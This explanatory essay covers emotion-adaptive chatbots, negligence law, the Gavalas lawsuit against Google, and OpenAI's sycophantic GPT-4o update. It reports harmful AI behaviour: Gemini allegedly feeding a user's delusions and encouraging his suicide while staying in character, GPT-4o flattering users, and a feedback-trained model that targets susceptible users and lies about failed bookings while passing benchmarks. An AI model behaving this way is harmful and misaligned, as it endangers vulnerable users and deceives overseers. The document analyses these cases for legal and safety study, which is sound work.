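# Duties of care for AI systems that adapt their tone to a user's emotions

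## How a chatbot reads and answers emotion, and what a duty of care is

In affect adaptation, a conversational AI system changes its wording, warmth or voice in response to its estimate of the user's emotional state. Examples include a telephone assistant that slows down when a caller sounds angry and a companion chatbot (one offered or used for an ongoing social or emotional relationship) that starts a conversation by asking about last week's breakup. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to someone. Who can enforce it depends on whether it rests on court-made law, on a statute or only on ethics. Much of the argument about what companies owe the users of adaptive systems is about which steps are reasonable, and that depends on how the systems work and how often they misread people.

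### The adaptation loop

A chatbot adapts to a user's emotions in a loop. It takes in the user's words and, in some products, their voice or face, and estimates their emotional state. It combines this estimate with any information it has stored about the user, chooses a style and replies. The user's reaction becomes the next input. The type of input matters in the European Union, where the legal definition of emotion recognition covers only inference from biometric data.

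The estimate can be an explicit label. The prompt in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) lists 27 emotions plus "neutral" and tells a language model to return the labels that fit a text and nothing else. Other software can store such a label or act on it, and an engineer can check it afterwards.

A chatbot can also read emotion implicitly, without producing a label. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern for each emotion, and artificially strengthening a pattern changed what the model wrote. The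 model had separate patterns for the emotion of whoever was speaking and for that of the other party. Most patterns followed the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a person's mood over time. They also responded to more than tone. In one test, a cheerful user reported that a painkiller had worked, and the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger when the researchers changed the dose in the message from safe to dangerous. A company whose system works this way has no simple log of the emotions the system attributed to a user.

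Voice products come in two main designs. A pipeline turns speech into text, passes the transcript to a language model and reads the answer out in a synthetic voice. Transcription discards the tone, unless the developer adds a separate classifier that detects emotion in the audio and sends a label to the language model. A voice-native model processes the audio directly, with one network handling both words and tone.

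The voice-native design should respond better to tone, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, found that existing speech-to-speech models fitted their replies to the speaker's tone no better than pipelines did. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, report that speech models can recognise a fearful voice or a child's voice but often ignore it in open conversation. Adding a simple instruction about such cues narrowed the gap, which suggests that the models already had the information but weren't using it. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, likewise found that some systems rely largely on the transcript even when they have the audio.

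*TASTE2* (2026) points out that a user who sounds distressed needs different words as well as a gentler tone. The user's tone can also change a system's behaviour in unintended ways. *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, kept the user's words fixed and re-synthesised them in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. The model's safety score varied by 4.5 points depending on the user's voice and was highest for happy speech, while the emotion expressed in the model's own voice hardly changed.

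Persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, extends the loop over weeks or months. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) list it among the conditions that can make an empathic reply harmful, along with constant availability and commercial incentives to keep users engaged. They argue that the harm usually comes from the combined effect of many replies on the user's beliefs and attachments, rather than from any one sentence, since each reply may be fluent, warm and locally appropriate. A wrong guess about a user's mood, once stored, can also affect every later conversation.

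Developers may also use the user's reactions in later training. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), which compared Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, found that OpenAI and xAI report in their technical documents that they train on user data. If people tend to rate warm or flattering replies highly, training on those ratings makes the model warmer for everyone. OpenAI partly blamed this effect for a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

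### The same sentence in two voices

Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "I'm not going tomorrow." The assistant's memory records that the user has already skipped two gatherings with friends this month. The sentence is probably just a change of plan if the user sounds calm, but it may follow a quarrel, a panic attack or something worse if the user's voice is shaking. A pipeline without an emotion classifier gets the same four words in both cases.

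One policy is to mirror the user's mood, answering a calm user calmly and a distressed user in a heavy, worried tone. People may feel understood, but a worried reply can also convince them that things are as bad as they seem. Xu and colleagues call this mechanism amplification, in which a small misjudgement in the reply has an outsized effect on someone who is struggling to regulate an emotion. Mirroring can also fail people in serious trouble who sound calm, because the chatbot assumes they are as calm as they sound.

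Another policy is to soothe. The assistant tells the distressed user that staying home is fine and that it is always there to talk. This may well help tonight. But the user has already skipped two gatherings, and the reassurance makes it easier to skip a third. The assistant also begins to replace the user's friends. The calm user, who only had a change of plan, may find the reassurance odd or patronising.

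The assistant could instead give both users the same plain, even-toned reply, perhaps a question about what changed, so that it never acts on a misread mood. But the user in tears would then get a cool answer, and the assistant would miss any danger that shows only in the voice. Xu and colleagues reject the assumption that less empathy is always safer. An assistant that stops acknowledging distress can hurt people whose distress comes partly from others not believing them, and users whom one platform turns away may move to another with fewer safeguards.

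Any policy a company picks will suit some users and harm others, since the same empathic sentence can console one person, entrap a second and strengthen a delusion in a third. A mixed policy looks more promising. The system would keep an even tone by default and ask a direct question when the user's voice and stored history both point to trouble, which only works if it can read emotion in the voice.

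### How reliable the estimate is

Models identify emotion in text well when the words make the feeling clear, and much worse otherwise. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on transcripts from three collections of speech, with six or seven emotions to choose from. The model picked the right emotion for 83% of sentences written to express one, 59% of lines from the television series *Friends* and 54% of utterances in unscripted opinion videos. Adding sound helped with the sentences written to express an emotion, where OpenAI's GPT-audio model reached 91% at best. On the *Friends* lines, the same model did worse with sound, scoring 54 to 58%, compared with 60 to 61% from the transcript alone.

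Jing and Laban also measured the mismatch between the emotion in a speaker's words and the emotion in their voice. The invented user, whose words are plain but whose voice shakes, is an example of this mismatch. When GPT-audio received the audio, each standard deviation of mismatch raised its odds of error by 15 to 25%, depending on the collection.

Accuracy drops further when the words give no clue to the emotion. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had speakers perform short scripts that could plausibly fit several emotions, then tested six audio systems on 280 of the recordings. Guessing among the seven emotions would score 14.3%. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 44.3%, and the average was 35.1%. The systems answered "neutral" for 45% of the clips. They recognised fear only 15% of the time and called it neutral almost half the time. This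 pattern is more worrying than the averages, because a company relying on such a system to pass frightened callers to a human could miss most of them. The recordings were performances, all in an American accent, so real callers may be easier or harder to read.

Chatbots are worst at recognising mild emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight voice-native models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 353 tasks synthesised in neutral and frustrated voices. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard short excerpts from 50 of the tasks, classified the voice correctly 65.3% of the time. Seven of the eight models recognised strong, acted anger in 73 to 100% of clips. The two models whose internals could be examined did encode some of the frustration.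 A simple classifier trained on their audio-processing layers distinguished the frustrated clip from its neutral twin 67 to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the time the models began to answer, this signal had weakened, in one of them to chance level.

These are general-purpose models, and software built for the job can do better. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two open speech models without special training, and they scored below dedicated emotion classifiers on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison. Rewording the instruction changed one model's score by more than 20 points on 11 datasets. A pipeline with its own trained classifier may therefore be more dependable for spotting distress, and it produces a label that someone can audit.

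Even a correct reading does not guarantee a fitting reply. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept a user's words the same, varied the tone, and had models choose which of two replies suited it. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 65.3% when the prompt told it to attend to tone, and the median human scored 63%. In cases where the model could both name the emotion from the audio and pick the right reply when given the emotion in writing, it still chose wrongly from the audio 26% of the time. People did much better than models in longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when and why the user had become frustrated. People scored around 90% there, and no model reached 55%. The study tested models as judges of replies, not as speakers, and several of the models are now old, but knowing when and why someone's mood changed is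 a large part of careful listening.

Almost all these figures measure agreement with a label that came from an actor's instructions or an onlooker's opinion, but a duty of care concerns the user's actual state. People scowl when they concentrate as well as when they are angry, and many angry people do not scowl. Often there is no single right label. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that many lines in the standard conversation datasets have no clearly agreed emotion.

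A few researchers have compared readings of emotion with what people say they feel. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Language models matched those labels poorly but did better than human readers. The models scored 0.40 on a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions and has 1 as a perfect match. Human readers scored 0.32 if they shared the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they did not. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) found a similar limit for models of that period, none of which exceeded 40% accuracy on emotions that writers had disclosed themselves.

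The result is starker for speech. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared model predictions with speakers' own ratings of unscripted monologues. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the predictions scored near 0 for how agitated or calm the speakers felt and around 0.3 for how good or bad they felt. Human observers agreed with the speakers about as poorly. But agreement on good versus bad rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something personally important. People who confide in a companion chatbot are often doing that, so inference may work better there than the averages suggest, at least for telling good feelings from bad.

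An emotion estimate is therefore weak evidence of what a particular person feels at a given moment. Debaupte and colleagues advise companies to treat it as one uncertain signal and never as the sole basis for action. The figures also matter legally, because a company that has seen them can foresee the mistakes.

### The four elements of negligence

In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada, the usual claim for harm caused by carelessness is negligence. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

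Duty means that the law required the defendant to take care towards the claimant. Drivers owe such a duty to other road users, and manufacturers owe one to the people who use their goods. For a new kind of relationship, such as the one between a chatbot company and its users, courts generally consider how foreseeable the harm was, how close the parties were, and whether there are policy reasons against liability.

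A defendant breaches its duty of care when it does less than a reasonable company would have done in its place. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Showing a crisis line's number costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a death justifies it. Paying staff to listen to every call costs a great deal, and whether the formula requires it depends on the users and on how well cheaper measures work.

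Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to count it. The "but for" part is difficult to apply to adaptive systems because a user who was already distressed might have come to harm anyway. Testing it means reconstructing how the conversation would have gone with a different reply.

Damage means a kind of loss that the law compensates, such as physical injury or death. Distress alone often does not qualify, or does so only under narrow conditions. This limit matters for chatbots because emotional dependence (reliance on a system for emotional support that is hard to give up and crowds out other people or activities) may cause years of harm without any physical injury.

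Suppose the invented user with the shaking voice is badly hurt that night. If a claim followed, neither side's case would be obviously weak. The claimant's lawyers would want the company's own test results. If these showed that the emotion classifier missed most frightened voices, and the company relied on it anyway, the company would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. The company would answer that no product on the market does much better, that human listeners also miss a good deal, and that the injury would have happened whatever the assistant had replied.

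### Loyalty, defective products and statutes

A fiduciary duty of loyalty, which trustees owe to beneficiaries and lawyers owe to clients, is stricter than a duty of care. A fiduciary must put the other person's interests ahead of its own and avoid conflicts between the two, and a court can make it give up a profit from disloyalty even if the client lost nothing. A company with only a duty of care may pursue its own profit if it takes reasonable precautions. For example, it could screen every conversation effectively for signs of crisis while also tuning the assistant's soothing manner to sell more subscriptions. A court might find that this meets a duty of care, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a duty of loyalty. Companies that sell to consumers are not normally fiduciaries, although some legal scholars want that status for firms that hold intimate data.

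Under strict product liability, the claimant does not, at least in theory, have to prove that the company was careless. The claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Many American courts expect the claimant to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which brings back some of the reasoning about precautions. A claimant might argue that a companion chatbot built to mirror a user's despair was defective because the company could have built one that did not. The maker would probably reply that a chatbot is a service, or that its output is speech, and that neither is a product.

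A statutory duty comes from a legislature, which can spell out the required steps, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine or referring a user who mentions suicide to a crisis service. A regulator can often penalise a company for missing a step before anyone is harmed. Some statutes also let injured users sue, while others leave enforcement to officials. In many American states, breaking a safety statute also counts as evidence of breach in a negligence claim, or even establishes it. But a list of steps covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, so a company can comply fully while its system does harm in some other way.

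*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* describes the patchwork of international agreements, national regulation, voluntary ethics principles and company terms of use that currently applies to users. Voluntary principles may express an ethical duty of care, but users usually cannot sue to enforce them.

### Who may bear the duty

Up to three companies can be involved in one conversation. The model developer trains the underlying model, which largely determines how warm it is and how well it detects distress. The provider offers the system to users, whether or not it trained the model, and usually controls memory, monitoring and any decision to bring in a human. A business customer licenses a system and offers it to its own customers, which may make it a provider too. One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

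Control over affect adaptation can be split between a developer and a business that uses its model. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* shows businesses how to switch on "affective dialog", a setting that makes one Gemini voice model respond to the user's tone. A reasonable precaution may need both the developer's knowledge of how well the feature performs in tests and the business's knowledge of whether its callers are booking flights or grieving. An injured user can sue more than one company, and contracts between the companies can shift the cost among them but don't normally remove the user's claim. Finding a responsible person inside a company is harder. The same comparison of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek found that none of the four named on its web pages who was accountable for responsible AI.

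The best-known ruling so far was against a business customer, Air Canada. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation its website chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, and the tribunal found one. But the loss was part of an air fare and followed from one wrong answer about refunds. Harm that builds up over months of warm, individually harmless replies would be much harder to prove.

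## Gemini Live and the death of Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet on 4 March 2026 in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, this was the first such suit against Google. Unlike the Air Canada passenger, the family has to prove that harm built up over many conversations. Part of their case concerns Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, which raises the question of whether Gavalas's conversations used affective dialog.

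### What affective dialog does

"Gemini Live" refers both to the spoken conversation mode in the consumer app and to the Gemini Live API, which lets other companies build voice products on Google's models. The API has a setting called affective dialog. When it is on, according to Google Cloud, the model "attempts to understand and respond based on the tone of voice" and the user's emotional expressions.

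Developers turn on affective dialog by adding one line, `enable_affective_dialog=True`, to the setup message that opens each session. The instructions describe no setting for how strongly the model reacts and no emotion label returned to the developer. A business that follows them will know that the model is reacting to its callers' tone, but not how the model interpreted any particular caller's tone.

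The setting applies to only one model, gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio. Google tells developers that the section doesn't apply to the newer gemini-3.8-live, but doesn't explain whether that model always responds to tone or never does. Google does say on the same page that the newer model includes proactive audio, which lets the model stay silent when nobody is addressing it.

Gavalas used the consumer app, and neither these instructions nor Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* mentions whether the app had affective dialog. The family's case does not seem to depend on it either. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, an online summary of the litigation, describes the voice allegation as a claim that Google engineered Gemini Live to increase the time people spend talking. A lifelike voice could do that without responding to the user's tone. Gavalas activated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which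 is not the model in the developer instructions, though the app may have used a separate model for speech. It is therefore unproven that affective dialog played any part in his conversations, but Google's configuration records could show whether it did.

### The family's account

No court has tested the account that follows, which comes from the complaint as journalists and legal publications have reported it.

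Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans. Within days the conversations resembled a romance. He subscribed to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, for what CBS News quotes as "true AI companionship", and soon afterwards activated Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also tried Gemini Live, the voice mode, and found it "kind of creepy" and "way too real", according to court documents quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the family's claim that the product's tone shifted after he started using the voice mode. They also blame Gemini's persistent memory.

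The chatbot took on the persona of a wife called Xia and addressed Gavalas as "my king". AI Law Wiki reports that the chatbot began calling itself Xia, but The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws on the lawsuit and on transcripts seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Gavalas chose the name. If he set up the persona, Google can more easily present the conversations as a game he asked for, whereas the family can present them as the product's own behaviour if the chatbot created it. The full transcript would presumably show who did.

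The romantic conversations then turned to conspiracy. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports the family's claim that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from digital captivity. The family says Gemini also convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset".

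The family alleges that from 29 September, Gemini sent Gavalas on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport to obtain a robot body for it. The messages contained real addresses. One mission, which failed, called for him to stage a "catastrophic accident", which the family describes as a plan for mass casualties. On 1 October the chatbot began to present death as the way for the two of them to be together, and when Gavalas wrote that he was afraid of dying, it reassured him. He died the next day, and his father found his body days later.

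The family's lawyers argue that none of this was a malfunction, because Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to "treat user distress as a storytelling opportunity rather than a safety crisis".

### The 38 flags

According to AI Law Wiki, the complaint alleges that Google's own systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times for "sensitive query" activity related to self-harm and violence, and that Google did nothing.

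This is hard to reconcile with a passage CBS News quotes from the complaint: "No self-harm detection was triggered, no escalation controls were activated". Both could be true if a "sensitive query" flag is only a label in a log, and "detection" means an alarm that triggers a response. But if Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times, as Google maintains, then something in the system had recognised the risk of self-harm. That might have been the language model itself, reacting to his words, rather than a separate crisis classifier (a model that scans conversations for signs of danger).

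The number is also second-hand. AI Law Wiki attributes it to the complaint, but that page wrongly calls the Gavalas case the first wrongful death suit to blame any AI chatbot. Fortune (2026) notes that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI the previous August. The quotation in CBS News is better evidence of what the family pleaded than the number is.

Even if the figure is right, its significance depends on when the flags appeared. If Google's systems raised them steadily from August onwards, the company had weeks to look at the account. If they all came during the last four days, that is nearly ten a day, a much stronger warning but one that left very little time to act. The number of other accounts that collect 38 flags also matters. If there are few, having a person read them all would cost little, and Google would struggle to justify not doing so under Learned Hand's formula.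 If novelists and crime enthusiasts routinely collect as many, the burden is far heavier, and the main issue becomes how accurate such flags are.

### A crisis referral inside a story

Google says the chatbot told Gavalas that it was an AI and repeatedly directed him to a crisis line. It also says that it builds its safeguards with medical and mental health professionals, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". A Google spokesperson described the chats as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*.

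Repeated referrals are evidence of care, since directing a person to trained help is the standard precaution. But Google's statement doesn't include the referrals' dates, their wording or what Gemini wrote next. A referral on 1 October that ended the story would be very different from one in August, or from one that the chatbot followed with another message as Xia.

Reminding Gavalas that Gemini was an AI would probably have achieved little. According to his family, he believed he was talking to a conscious AI that Google was holding captive, and the statement "I am an AI" is consistent with that belief. To contradict it, Gemini would have had to say that it was not conscious, that no robot body was waiting near the airport and that no agents were following him. Companies need a different reminder for users who mistakenly believe an AI is conscious and in distress, because this one protects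 people who think they are talking to a human.

Giving the user a hotline number has a similar problem. He has to trust a stranger to call it, and in the alleged story the authorities were hunting Gavalas and his father was working for a foreign power. Someone who believes this may think that the number is a trap, or that the captive AI's guards forced it to give the number. If the persona returns in the next message, he has every reason to think that the persona is real and that the warning only interrupted it.

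The spokesperson's description of the chats as role-play therefore helps Google less than it may seem to. It explains why a model might write such things without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, since people often ask chatbots for thrillers and love stories, and adults are entitled to them. But it also implies that Gemini gave the referrals during the role-play and then continued it. Once a user talks about his own death, a reasonable provider arguably has to end the fiction and not resume it.

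That precaution has drawbacks. The system would sometimes interrupt a novelist, which is a minor one. It might also take away a companion at the worst moment, and Xu and colleagues warn that less empathy is not always safer. The better version would keep talking, but drop the persona and plainly deny the false beliefs. This might not persuade a man with a firmly held delusion, who might conclude that someone had tampered with Xia. Still, if the family's account is accurate, Gavalas trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his father, so a denial from the chatbot may have been more likely to persuade him than one from anyone else.

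### What emotional adaptation could have added

Some evidence suggests that the voice mattered, but it is weak. Gavalas found Gemini Live "way too real", and his family says the product's tone changed around then, but his description could fit any fluent synthetic voice. Yang and colleagues also found that the speech models of 2025 matched their replies to a speaker's tone no better than systems working from transcripts, which gives reason to doubt that the model was responding closely to how he sounded. Another family claims that OpenAI's ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg before he killed his mother, so this kind of harm does not seem to require Google's voice feature.

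Adaptation through words is a stronger candidate. In the exchanges quoted in the complaint, Gavalas said outright that he was afraid to die, so detecting his fear did not require a classifier. The replies were tender and addressed the fear directly, which suggests that the model recognized it. More accurate emotion recognition would not have helped him. If the quotations are fair, the failure was that the chatbot treated his fear as a discomfort to relieve. Fear of death helps keep people alive, and a system that soothes every negative emotion will soothe that fear too. A company could test for this before release by checking whether a model ever reassures a user about a danger that ought to frighten them.

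Memory may have contributed as much as tone to Gavalas's alleged decline. A chatbot with stored memory of earlier conversations can greet a user as a husband with a mission under way. Without it, he would have to rebuild the story in each new conversation, and he may have doubts by then. A role for memory would fit how quickly he is said to have declined, although a single very long conversation can have the same effect without any stored memory.

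### What the family would have to prove

Mealey's *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (2026) describes the suit as a survival and wrongful death complaint with an added claim under California's unfair competition law. A survival claim covers what Jonathan Gavalas could have sued for had he lived, and a wrongful death claim covers his family's own loss. The unfair competition law mainly offers court orders and refunds rather than damages, which suits a family that also wants a court to make Google change the product. The suit is based on theories of negligence and defective design.

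On either theory, the family has to connect a particular failing to the death, and what they need to prove depends on the failing they choose. If they argue that Google should have had a person review the flagged conversations, they would need the date of each flag. They would also need some reason to believe that a reviewer would have understood the danger and that a call to Gavalas's family or the police would have brought help in time. If they argue instead that Gemini should have left the story as soon as he mentioned dying, the timing is easier to prove because the chatbot was already talking with him, but they would have to persuade a jury that he would have listened.

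Some of this can be tested. Google, or an expert with access to the model, could replay the transcripts up to a given message with memory off or a different safety instruction, and see how the chatbot replies. They would need many replays because the model's output varies between runs. They could then estimate fairly well how often a safer design would have produced a safer reply, but not how Gavalas would have answered it. Each replay also becomes less informative after the first changed message, because the rest of his messages were responses to the original conversation.

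Evidence about his life would have to fill that gap. The Decoder reports that he had no documented history of mental health problems, which helps the family because it removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Google could reply that many people with serious illness have no diagnosis, and that a psychotic episode might have begun that autumn whatever software he used. In that case, the chatbot could have drawn its plot from delusions he already had. That would be hard to argue if the transcript shows that the federal agents and the captive AI first appeared in Gemini's messages.

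Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own decision, which breaks the causal link to someone else's earlier negligence. Many make an exception where the defendant's conduct produced the state of mind that led to the suicide. The family alleges that the chatbot first created Gavalas's delusion and then urged death as the way out of it, which fits that exception closely if they can prove it. A claim that Google only failed to notice a man in trouble would fit it much less well.

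Google's statement may bear on whether the harm was foreseeable. The company wrote that its models generally perform well in "these types of challenging conversations", and so acknowledged that such conversations happen and that it has some measure of how its models handle them. The family's lawyers will want to see the failures in those measurements.

### The motion to dismiss

None of this evidence has come before the court yet, because Google moved to dismiss the case in mid-May 2026. On such a motion, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy, so how often Gemini mentioned a hotline does not matter at this stage.

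MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's main argument that the family frames its claims around design but is really suing over the chatbot's output. Google says courts have consistently refused to apply product liability to ideas and their effect on a listener. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that the company also argues that chatbot outputs are too dynamic for product liability to suit them, and that the father has no basis for his unfair competition claims.

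The family replied in June. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) quotes their position that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all", and that a dangerous product gains no constitutional protection by imitating human language. Google's answer, the latest known step, left the motion for the judge to decide. MLex covered it on 16 July in *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). In the reply, Google calls the decision about when Gemini should refuse to respond an editorial judgment, and argues that the First Amendment protects people who use expressive tools as well as those who speak.

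The line between design and output is awkward for both sides. A memory feature or a setting like affective dialog is plainly design, since an engineer can switch it off without editing anything the model writes. A case built on such features would let the family avoid much of the free speech argument, but the evidence of causation is weakest for those features. The strongest evidence is what Gemini allegedly wrote in the last four days, which Google says the law protects. The refusal to break character falls somewhere between design and output. Google trained the model and chose its safeguards, which looks like design, but those choices show only in what the model writes.

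The judge has some recent guidance, but none of it is binding. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a wrongful death claim against the maker of Character.AI go ahead. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) announced in November a newer suit against Google over Gemini, on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. If the Gavalas case survives, the family can demand the complete transcripts, the record of flags and the settings of the voice model. If the judge dismisses it permanently, Google will probably never have to produce them in this case.

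## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tests of warmth training

In 2025 OpenAI published, without a court order, two accounts of how it had trained and tested an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The accounts give OpenAI's own version of its mistake, but they describe what the company knew before the release, which is information that someone suing for negligence usually has difficulty obtaining.

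### How the update made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admits to more than excessive praise. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

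The cause was in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published its scoring formula, but an example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job without savings. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the developer rewards only quality, the frank answer wins. If approval counts equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 12, even though the quality scores are the same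 as before.

OpenAI's explanation is close to this. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. It doesn't explain how memory did this, but a plausible reason is that a model with a record of someone's opinions and plans has more to agree with.

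In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when they read it. Someone who quits their job because of an answer they liked, then later regrets it, is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version, but the A/B test relied partly on the same approval that the training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing that approval was the problem.

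Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model warned that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Other staff were researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

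OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

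On breach, OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is easier to defend than its failure to test for sycophancy. The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that held back every release on a hunch would release very little. But staff knew about the risk of sycophancy, the company's own published rules discouraged it, and a set of test conversations costs little compared with training a model. The quick reversal counts in OpenAI's favour, although a user deciding whether to stop taking medication could have been harmed in the few days it took.

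OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle changes. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later fixes to prove earlier negligence, but the promises are relevant to harm that occurred after OpenAI made them. Since May 2025, no developer has been able to claim convincingly that the danger of sycophancy was unknown.

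### How a model can learn to target susceptible users

About six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. If users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training.

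The researchers then made only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. These users had short background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made independent decisions. Even when the susceptible users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

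This happens because the model is rewarded for users' approval, and it gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2% who approve of it. Nobody has to intend this. The model doesn't need an explicit label, since the effect persisted when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, so these tests did not reveal its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in a travel-booking task, the model trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings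 and learned to talk customers out of booking.

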